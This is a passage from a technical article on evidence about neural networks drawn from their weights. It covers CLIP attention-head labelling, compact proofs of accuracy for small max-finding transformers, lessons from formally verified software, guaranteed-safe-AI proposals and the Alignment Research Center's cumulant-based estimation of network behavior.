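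The method applies singular value decomposition to each head's OV matrix, splitting it into 64 pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction that the head reads, one that it writes, and a number for the strength of the connection between them. Gentile and colleagues projected the written directions into the shared space and compared them with phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. An algorithm then approximated each direction by a weighted sum of a few phrases, favoring phrases that were close to the direction and similar to each other.

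They did this for the last four of the model's 24 layers, which have 16 heads each, for a total of 4,096 directions. For one direction, the algorithm chose "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another, it chose "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so a person would probably label that direction "two". Even with 50 phrases, the sums did not reproduce every direction exactly. The coherence of the phrases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm favors coherent phrases.

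Tests with images are more informative. Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick out directions with relevant labels, then removed or rescaled those directions and measured the effect:

| Change to the model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove directions about backgrounds | Accuracy on the hardest group of bird photos with misleading backgrounds | 47.9% | 70.6% |
| Remove as many random directions | Same | 47.9% | 45.1% |
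| Remove directions about unsafe content | Safe match in the top 10 results for an unsafe text query | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Remove directions about unsafe content | Safe match in the top 10 results for an unsafe image query | 38.9% | 40.4% |
| Rescale directions by relevance to flowers | Accuracy in naming flower species | 76.5% | 77.5% |

The bird result is good evidence that the background labels were right, since removing random directions did not help. The results for unsafe content are much weaker. The changes are small, and a version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

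The labels come from CLIP's text encoder, not from the OV matrices. Gentile and colleagues ran the encoder, which had learned what phrases mean from captioned images, on the ConceptNet phrases. They left the QK matrices for future work, so their labels describe what a head can add to the residual stream but not which parts of an image it attends to. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that researchers still struggle to explain why a language model attends to a particular token.

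## Proving a network's accuracy, with and without its mechanism

We can calculate an attention-only transformer's output on any one text from its tables alone. For a small network, we can also use the same kind of tables to guarantee how well it does across all its inputs, which is usually what people want to know. Gross and colleagues wrote compact proofs that give such guarantees for networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They call this task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the network receives.

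Each network is a one-layer transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer or layer normalization. It takes the numbers as tokens and gives its answer at the position of the last one. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible ones. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly, so they had learned something more general than a list of examples.

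### How the networks find the largest number

The researchers split the network into five tables and examined them in one network, then checked in all 151 that the same description held.

The most important part of the QK table covers pairs of final number and attended number. A single pattern makes up nearly all of it: the largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. In that pattern, the score hardly depends on the final number but rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by one. After softmax, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller.

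The OV table shows that the head copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

At the average rate, 40 receives about 92% of the attention in the sequence 10, 40, 38, 5, and 38 receives almost all the rest, so the network mostly copies 40. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are harder. With one 40 and three 39s, the 40 receives only about 53% of the attention.

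The other three tables cover the effect of position on attention, the effect of position on the logits, and the direct path from the final number to the logits. Their entries are small. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### A theorem and a calculation

Each proof has two parts. One is a computer program that takes a network's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. The other is a theorem about that program:

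program's output ≤ true accuracy, for every network of this design

If the program returns 0.95 for a trained network, the theorem implies that the network answers at least 95% of sequences correctly. The theorem is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure the proof's tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

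A program that ignores the weights and always returns 0 satisfies the theorem, but its guarantee is vacuous. At the other extreme, a brute-force program returns the fraction of all 16.8 million sequences that the network gets right. The theorem is then trivial, because its two sides are equal by definition.

Between these extremes, a proof can rest on checking only some of the sequences, as Gross explained in an interview with Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Someone who checks half of the sequences, and finds the network right on all of them, has proved an accuracy of at least 50%. The accuracy proved this way grows in proportion to the work, and the checking requires no understanding of the network. Knowing the mechanism helps if it leads to a better guarantee for the same work.

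A proof must account for the parts of the network that a mechanism leaves out. An ordinary ablation can show only that these parts make little difference on the inputs researchers try. In a compact proof, the program gives the unexplained parts the most harmful values they could take on any input, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the answer is still correct with those values, it is correct with any others those parts could take.

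For example, suppose the correct answer is 40, the head favors 40 over 39 by at least 12, and the direct path never favors 39 over 40 by more than 5. Then 40 stays ahead by at least 7 whatever the final number is, so the program doesn't have to try each final number. But the shortcut can make a guarantee too low. The direct path may favor the wrong answer most strongly only on sequences where the head has a very large lead, but the program adds the two worst cases as if they occurred together.

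### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The simplest proof that uses the network's structure is called the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on a property of weighted averages.

The head's output is an average over the four positions, weighted by attention. Any weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms, but this fact alone guarantees only 0% accuracy, because in the worst case all the attention goes to a wrong number. The proof also has to use the attention each number actually receives.

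Suppose that the sequence is 20, 30, 50, 10, and consider one particular wrong answer. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Number in the sequence | Attention before dividing by the total | Effect on the wrong answer's lead over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | −20 |
| 30 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong answer's lead is the attention-weighted average of the effects:

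(16 × (−20) + 4 × 5 + 1 × 10 + 1 × 0) / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = −290/22 = −13.2

A negative lead means that 50 wins. Now replace the 30 with a second 20, and then try two 30s instead:

| Sequence | Wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 50, 10 | −300/19 = −15.8 |
| 20, 30, 50, 10 | −290/22 = −13.2 |
| 30, 30, 50, 10 | −280/25 = −11.2 |

The mixed sequence's fraction falls between the other two. Adding the numerators and adding the denominators of those two gives −580/44, which equals the mixed sequence's −290/22. A fraction formed this way from two others with positive denominators always lies between them. So if the network rejects the wrong answer on 20, 20, 50, 10 and on 30, 30, 50, 10, it must also reject the wrong answer on the mixture. Gross and colleagues call this a form of convexity and prove a version that also allows for the effects of position.

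The program therefore has to try only "pure sequences", which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. It also doesn't try different orders separately, because it assumes the worst-case effect of position. This leaves 178,816 cases.

The program then counts how many full sequences these cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the final number is 10, and two of the other three places hold numbers below 50. Each of those two places has 50 candidates. If 45 of them pass as pure sequences, then the network is also correct on every mixture of the 45, which covers 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences. The program counts the rest as wrong, even if the network answers some of them correctly.

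The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The networks get about 13,000 sequences wrong on average, but the proof leaves about 787,000 without a guarantee. It reduces the estimated work from 2⁴⁷ operations (about 140 trillion) to 2²⁵ (about 34 million). Part of this reduction comes from calculating the five tables once and looking up their entries, instead of running the whole network each time.

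This proof uses little of the network's mechanism. Gross told Filan that the only insight it needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. That token is the largest number, but the proof doesn't use this fact.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A proof uses more of the mechanism when the program has too little compute to try every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of this kind of proof, which is called sub-cubic.

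These variants use the finding that attention to a number rises with its size and hardly depends on the final number in the sequence. The program groups all numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the head copies the most harmful number in the group. It counts a sequence as wrong if the second-largest number is too close to the largest, because the grouping doesn't work for such sequences.

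The program also has to combine quantities without looking at all of them together. Suppose that the correct answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and that the program can afford to vary two of x, y and z at a time but not all three. Here y has two possible values:

| y | Smallest f | Average g | Smallest g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The smallest possible lead is 9, whichever value y has. A program that minimizes f and g separately takes f from the first row and g from the second, gets 0 + (−1) = −1, and so would have to count a correct answer as wrong.

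The "mean+diff trick" moves the average of g into the other term. The smallest value of f plus the average of g is 10 in both rows, and g is never more than 1 below its average. The guaranteed lead is therefore 10 − 1 = 9, which is exact in this example. In general, the trick works well when g depends mainly on y and only slightly on z, and examining the tables shows where this is so. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with the trick and 34.9% without it.

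| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with the QK table reduced to its main patterns | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, with a still cheaper treatment of the QK table | 31.6% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path simplified and a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

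The last guarantee covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it is vacuous. The network has not changed, and the parts that the proof simplifies are as small as before. The guarantee shrinks because the program uses only a crude limit on how much those parts could reduce accuracy, and such limits can grow quickly when errors pass through several matrices.

The table also shows that using more of the mechanism doesn't always save work at this size. Reducing the QK table to its main patterns takes slightly more operations than the plain sub-cubic proof and gives a weaker guarantee. The formulas for the amount of work predict that the reduction saves work only for larger networks and vocabularies.

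### Measuring what a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues also tried to measure how much understanding each proof uses. They used unexplained dimensionality, the number of free values someone would still need to fill in to describe the network's behavior completely, assuming the structure used by the proof is correct.

The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so the network could give any 64 logits on each of the 64⁴ sequences, which leaves 64⁵ = 2³⁰ free values. The cubic proof assumes that the logits come from the five tables in a known way but treats the tables' 12,800 entries as arbitrary, which leaves about 2¹⁴ free values. Most of the sub-cubic variants leave about 2¹³, and those that reduce the QK table to its main patterns leave about 2¹².

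Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues call a suggestive correlation. But most of the drop comes from splitting the network into tables, which requires knowing the network's design and not what it learned. The measure also doesn't account for how well the assumed structure fits the network. A proof that assumes a very simple structure with a bad fit could have few unexplained dimensions and still give a vacuous guarantee.

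The guarantee should therefore depend on how well the structure fits. Gross and colleagues tested this with the proofs that treat the QK table as a single pattern. Across the 151 networks, the guarantees were higher where that assumption was closer to the truth, even among proofs of the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit of the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. The guarantee is some evidence of how faithful a reading is, but other things affect it too.

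Guarantees from proofs of different lengths are hard to compare in this way. Across all the proofs, those that used more of the mechanism tended to give lower guarantees, because they were also shorter and discarded more detail. So the drop from 95.3% to 70.2% doesn't mean that the sub-cubic proof is based on a worse interpretation of the network.

### What a mechanism adds when brute force is possible

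For four numbers, the mechanism adds nothing to what we know about the network's accuracy. Brute force gives the exact accuracy in about a minute and a half, while every compact proof gives a lower figure.

Knowing the mechanism makes a proof quicker to check. "Compact" refers only to this checking time, and Gross told Filan that the count normally leaves out the time people spend studying the network. For a single small network, that study takes far longer than brute force would. It is easier to justify when many networks share a proof, since the same programs work on all 151 networks without changes. Gross also said the methods for limiting leftover errors carried over to later proofs about modular addition and group operations.

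A short proof may also explain why the network is accurate. The Alignment Research Center compares this to mathematicians' intuition that shorter proofs offer more insight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities philosophers look for in a good explanation. Jaburi has a stake in the approach, having written part of a proof for Gross and colleagues.

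Researchers have so far learned little new about the networks from the proofs, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they gained no qualitatively new insights. The proofs did show that the direct path can't depend much on the final number, because replacing the path with its average over final numbers hardly changed the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found no efficient way to check the OV table without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how those matrices produce copying.

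Gross told Filan that he began by wanting proofs about networks and came to see them mainly as a way to measure understanding. He hopes proofs could be used to grade automated interpretability. When an AI system labels every neuron in a network, it is hard to know how far to trust the labels. But anyone can check a proof the system produces and see how long it is and how much it guarantees, so an explanation that only sounds good is less likely to be accepted.

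The strongest practical argument is that a mechanism can still be useful when brute force is out of reach. Gross and colleagues trained networks on longer inputs and used the cubic proof again:

| Numbers in the input | Average accuracy | Cubic guarantee | Operations for the cubic proof | Operations for brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
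| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

A brute-force proof for 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

Sampling is an alternative to both brute force and the proof. Gross and colleagues used it to estimate the accuracies for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the estimates are much closer to 100% than the guarantees are. Someone who wants only the average accuracy would do better to sample. The proof's advantage is that it identifies a large set of sequences on which the network cannot fail, including some that nobody would think to try. For 20 numbers, that set contains 88.4% of all sequences on average, and the proof gives no assurance about the other 11.6%.

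The networks for these longer tasks still have one layer and no MLP, and the answer still depends on finding a single token. The results show that a mechanism can replace brute force as inputs get longer, but they don't show whether it can do so as networks get more complicated.

### What the proof establishes

Each of these proofs concludes with a statement about behavior, which is a lower bound on the share of sequences that a network answers correctly when all sequences are equally likely. Attention and copying don't appear in that conclusion.

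Filan objected that average accuracy is the wrong target for anyone worried about rare but disastrous failures. Gross replied that the program handles groups of inputs separately, so it is easy to give the dangerous groups more weight without changing the proof, although the guarantee might become much worse. The guarantee would be 0% if someone chose only sequences from the 4.7% that the cubic proof doesn't cover.

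Gross and colleagues found the mechanism by ordinary empirical work. To look for the proofs, Gross first set a limit on the amount of computation, such as the cube of the vocabulary size, then asked how much of the network's behavior he could capture within that limit.

The guarantees are valid even if the researchers misread the mechanism, because the theorem doesn't depend on it. A misreading would probably have made the program return a low number, and so a looser bound, but the network's accuracy would still have been at least that high.

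Some of the proofs are closer to testing than others. Brute force only runs the network, so it is complete behavioral evidence. The cubic program uses the five tables, without running the network on sequences, to calculate what would happen in 178,816 simplified cases, some of which combine effects that no real sequence could produce together. It still goes through these cases one by one, much as a tester would, and the argument from averages extends the result to everything else. The sub-cubic proofs replace more of this enumeration with reasoning about the tables, and they have the weakest guarantees.

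Even the cubic proof has two gaps. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds its results when it runs either the network or the program. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can limit the effect of rounding, but they left this for future work. The proof is also only on paper, so for now we rely on people having checked it. Gross told Filan that a proof assistant, which is software that checks each logical step, could verify it.

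## Program verification as a model for evidence from weights

Researchers were proving facts about programs long before anyone tried it with trained networks. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces the practice to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct using a method that Floyd generalized in 1967. A program's text, like a network's weights, determines what the computer should do on every input. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, concluded that people can in principle deduce every property of a program from its text. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quotes this claim and describes the dispute over it. That dispute and later studies of verified software give some idea of how much a proof about weights could establish.

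### One line of code

Consider an instruction that adds 1 to x and stores the result in y. A tester would run it on a few values of x and look at y. Someone who wants to verify it starts with a statement in three parts:

- precondition: x ≥ 0
- program: y := x + 1
- postcondition: y > 0

The statement means that if the precondition is true before the program runs, the postcondition is true afterwards. We can prove it by working backwards. The instruction sets y to x + 1, so y > 0 afterwards if x + 1 > 0 beforehand. If x is at least 0, then x + 1 is at least 1, so it is greater than 0. The proof covers infinitely many values of x, and we didn't have to run the program.

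But many computers store a whole number in 32 bits, where the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to it usually wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the postcondition is false even though the precondition was true. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that whole numbers can grow without limit, which isn't true of numbers stored in 32 bits. Changing the precondition to 0 ≤ x < 2,147,483,647 fixes the problem.

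Random tests could easily miss this failure. A tester who tried a billion random non-negative values would have about a 37% chance of hitting the one that fails. An experienced tester, however, would probably try the largest value early.

Real programming languages complicate this further. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed integer gets too large, so a compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, may do anything in that case. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three compilers that treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer.

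### Objections to proving programs correct

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he made an exception in the same essay for programs with few enough possible inputs to test them all. This brute-force approach was possible for the network that picks the largest of four numbers.

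In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that proofs would make people trust software. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, restate it and use it. Even then, mistakes can last for years, and one faulty proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven. A proof about a program doesn't get this scrutiny because it is too long and dull to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this would never happen with a real program.

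That prediction was wrong. Proof assistants now check each step, so nobody has to read the whole proof, and researchers have used them to verify a C compiler called CompCert and an operating system kernel called seL4. It is less clear how widely this approach can be used. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether building software with such proofs is practical.

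De Millo and colleagues' objections about specifications have lasted better. A specification states exactly what property a program must satisfy. People start with informal ideas of what they want a program to do, so somebody has to translate those ideas into a specification, and no formal proof can check that translation. De Millo and colleagues also argued that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. If programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other, both may end up containing the same mistake.

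In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. In the passages that Barwise quotes, Fetzer argues that conclusive proofs are possible for abstract algorithms but not for programs running on physical machines, because we can know how a machine behaves only from experience. Some defenders of verification answered that verification is closer to a physical science, which aims at accurate prediction. Barwise thought this conceded too much, since all applied mathematics involves proving theorems about a model and relying on the model to fit the world. Models of computers fit unusually well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

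### Where verified software fails

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without reporting an error.

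CompCert, one of these compilers, had six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end. One made a translated program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the parts of every other compiler that improve a program's speed, but none of those bugs in CompCert, where these parts were verified. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. This is itself evidence from testing. Csmith, which generated the test programs, didn't produce any with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, but the same kind of test had exposed faults in all the other compilers.

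Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16:

| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
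| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The interface code connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's interface code assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed when one didn't. Another crash happened in a function that came from verified code, which used up its available memory if a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof hadn't covered that memory limit. This is the same kind of failure as the 32-bit overflow.

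Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognized duplicate requests. The modified server could carry out the same request twice but still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification did not cover duplicates. In Chapar, a check meant to catch inconsistent data tested a condition that was always true. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could have let incorrect programs pass.

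Three research prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. Still, both studies found the verified parts far more reliable than the code and assumptions around them. The developers of seL4 seem to expect this, because they still test the system. One of them, Gerwin Klein, told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended.

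### Networks have no specification to start from

If proofs about networks followed the same pattern, we could trust them for the exact property they establish, and most mistakes would come from choosing the wrong property or describing the inputs badly. But for most networks, nobody has written down a property to prove. Programmers write a program to meet some requirement, while training adjusts weights until the network does well on examples. Modular addition and picking the largest number are exceptions because mathematics defines the right answer, but no such definition exists for recognizing a face or giving good advice.

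Researchers can instead study a trained network, write a specification of what it seems to compute, and prove that the network meets it. This specification comes from the network, so it isn't independent in the sense that De Millo and colleagues required. That doesn't matter if we only want to know what the network computes. But to know whether it computes what anyone wanted, we also need a requirement that comes from somewhere other than the network.

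An exact specification can also leave out something important. Suppose it requires a network to pick the largest of four numbers at least 95% of the time. Someone could alter an accurate network so that it fails whenever all four numbers are the same. There are only 64 such inputs, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.0004 percentage points. The altered network would still meet the specification, as the altered IronFleet server did.

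### Proofs that hold near a chosen input

Most tools for verifying trained networks prove a narrower property called local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. For a photo of a cat, a tool might prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1%. This specification involves only pixels and labels, so nobody has to define what a cat is.

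A simple way to prove robustness is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once. We can do this with the three-unit network from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1000 × ReLU(x − 99.9):

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 to 51 | 49 to 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 to 51 |
| 99 to 100 | 99 to 100 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 99 to 200 |

For every input between 49 and 51, the output is certain to stay within 1 of 50. The wide output range in the second row reveals the faulty unit only because we chose an input range that includes the fault. A hundred input ranges of that width would cover everything from 0 to 100. But for an image with 1,000 pixels, even splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. People therefore prove robustness around a sample of images, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to those images.

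The calculated ranges can also be too wide. If two units always produce the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a tool that tracks each unit's range separately can show only that it is between −1 and 1. More exact tools account for which ReLU units are active together, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units.

### Guarantees about the outside world

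Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, assuming that the world model is right

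Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. Even this conclusion is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The conditions may also change, for instance if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

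However, a world model can miss the same change. If it assumes people will keep driving as they do now and they don't, the proof will remain valid but no longer describe the road. Fetzer's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for ordinary software. Engineers know the rules of the 32-bit computer because they designed it, but nobody designed the other drivers. Barwise's reply, that models of computers fit unusually well, doesn't apply to a model of people.

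Dalrymple and colleagues address this by requiring a cautious world model, one that includes every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, allows for more than is likely to happen. For example, a model that allows for aggressive drivers would still be accurate when they appeared. But the more a model allows for, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe.

Writing the specification is also difficult. To require that a system never harms anyone, we need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general, and suggest using several specifications together or learning a range of plausible ones. The guarantee would then depend less on any one definition, but it wouldn't cover a harm that all the definitions left out.

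Both sides of this debate use bridges as an example. De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody can deduce logically that a bridge will stand. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. These claims are compatible, since the theory made bridges much safer without proving that any particular bridge would stand. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimated limit on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as computation increases.

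## Estimating behavior from weights without proof or sampling

Compact proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy than a network actually had, and random tests miss rare events. The Alignment Research Center's alternative is to calculate a best estimate of the network's behavior from its weights and revise it as people learn more about the network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the principle behind this approach, which is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

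### Estimates that are open to revision

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Roughly 1/ln N of the whole numbers up to N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)². This predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

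The same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and anyone who notices this has to discard the estimate. For twin primes, the connections mathematicians know about raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that many true statements have no proof. For example, if a function gives 0 or 1 for each whole number with no apparent pattern, its running average almost certainly stays above 0.01 after the first 100 numbers. This could fail only if the function had a hidden pattern, but a proof that it holds would also need a pattern. If parts of a trained network are like this function, it may be impossible to prove that the network is safe even when it is.

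Studying a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. The example assumes that somebody has established the independence by studying the system. If the conditions in fact always occurred together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

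An estimate can also get worse when someone adds a correct argument, which can't happen with a proof. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 50 of them +1 and 50 of them −1, and our default guess for each term is 0. Our estimate of the sum is then 0, which is right. If someone calculates only the positive terms, the estimate rises to 50. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people should be careful with estimates based on arguments from a source they don't trust.

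### What counts as mechanistic

The center calls its estimates mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. For example, a network that takes 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it corrects the first analysis only for those 100 inputs. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low, and it won't improve much until the estimator has a structural reason for the pattern.

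An estimator may therefore run the network, as long as it doesn't generalize from the runs. Generalizing is the risky step when a network behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere.

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator may need an explanation of the particular network. This explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people don't have to be able to understand it. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the conjecture requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

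The Alignment Research Center gives an example of why this might be true. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits, which an explanation can describe. Or, if only ten of the bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

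This is an intuition, not a proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It implies, for instance, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### From one unit to a whole network

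Wu and colleagues tested the idea on MLPs, which are networks made only of layers like the ReLU examples above, without attention. They used cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced in a simpler form. It follows a summary of all the values each layer could produce, rather than a single input through the network.

Consider a single ReLU unit whose input z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Negative inputs contribute nothing, so the unit's average output is

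∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The output has a variance of 0.341, so estimating its average by sampling would take about 340,000 runs for a typical error of 0.001. If the input has a standard deviation of s instead of 1, the average output is 0.399 × s.

Two units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and a third applies ReLU to the first minus the second. The first two each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0. If we treat them as independent, the variance of the difference is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Its standard deviation is then 0.826, and we estimate the third unit's average output as 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

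But the two units aren't independent, because whenever one is positive the other is 0. Their product is always 0, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including the covariance raises the variance of the difference to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate becomes 0.399. This estimate is exact, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z.

Covariances aren't always enough for an accurate estimate. If the final unit adds the two outputs instead, its input is the absolute value of z, which has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363. This input is never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance sometimes would be, so treating the input as Gaussian gives an estimated average output of 0.824 instead of the true 0.798. A better estimate has to account for the distribution being lopsided.

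Cumulants are statistics that record this kind of information. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships, and higher orders continue the series. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third order up is 0. The procedure for a whole network is:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track.
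2. Write down the cumulants of the input. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
3. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. This step adds no error.
4. At each ReLU layer, replace ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well where inputs are likely, use it to estimate the new cumulants, and drop the terms that should be small.
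5. After the last layer, report the means.

The method suits wide networks with random weights. Each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly Gaussian and only weakly correlated with the inputs of other units. The typical correlation is about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at width 256. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation c, the covariance of the ReLU outputs is

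0.25c + 0.08c² + smaller terms

When c is 1/16, the first term alone gives about 98% of the total. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true variance of 0.341, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore correct such cases separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

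### Results for random weights

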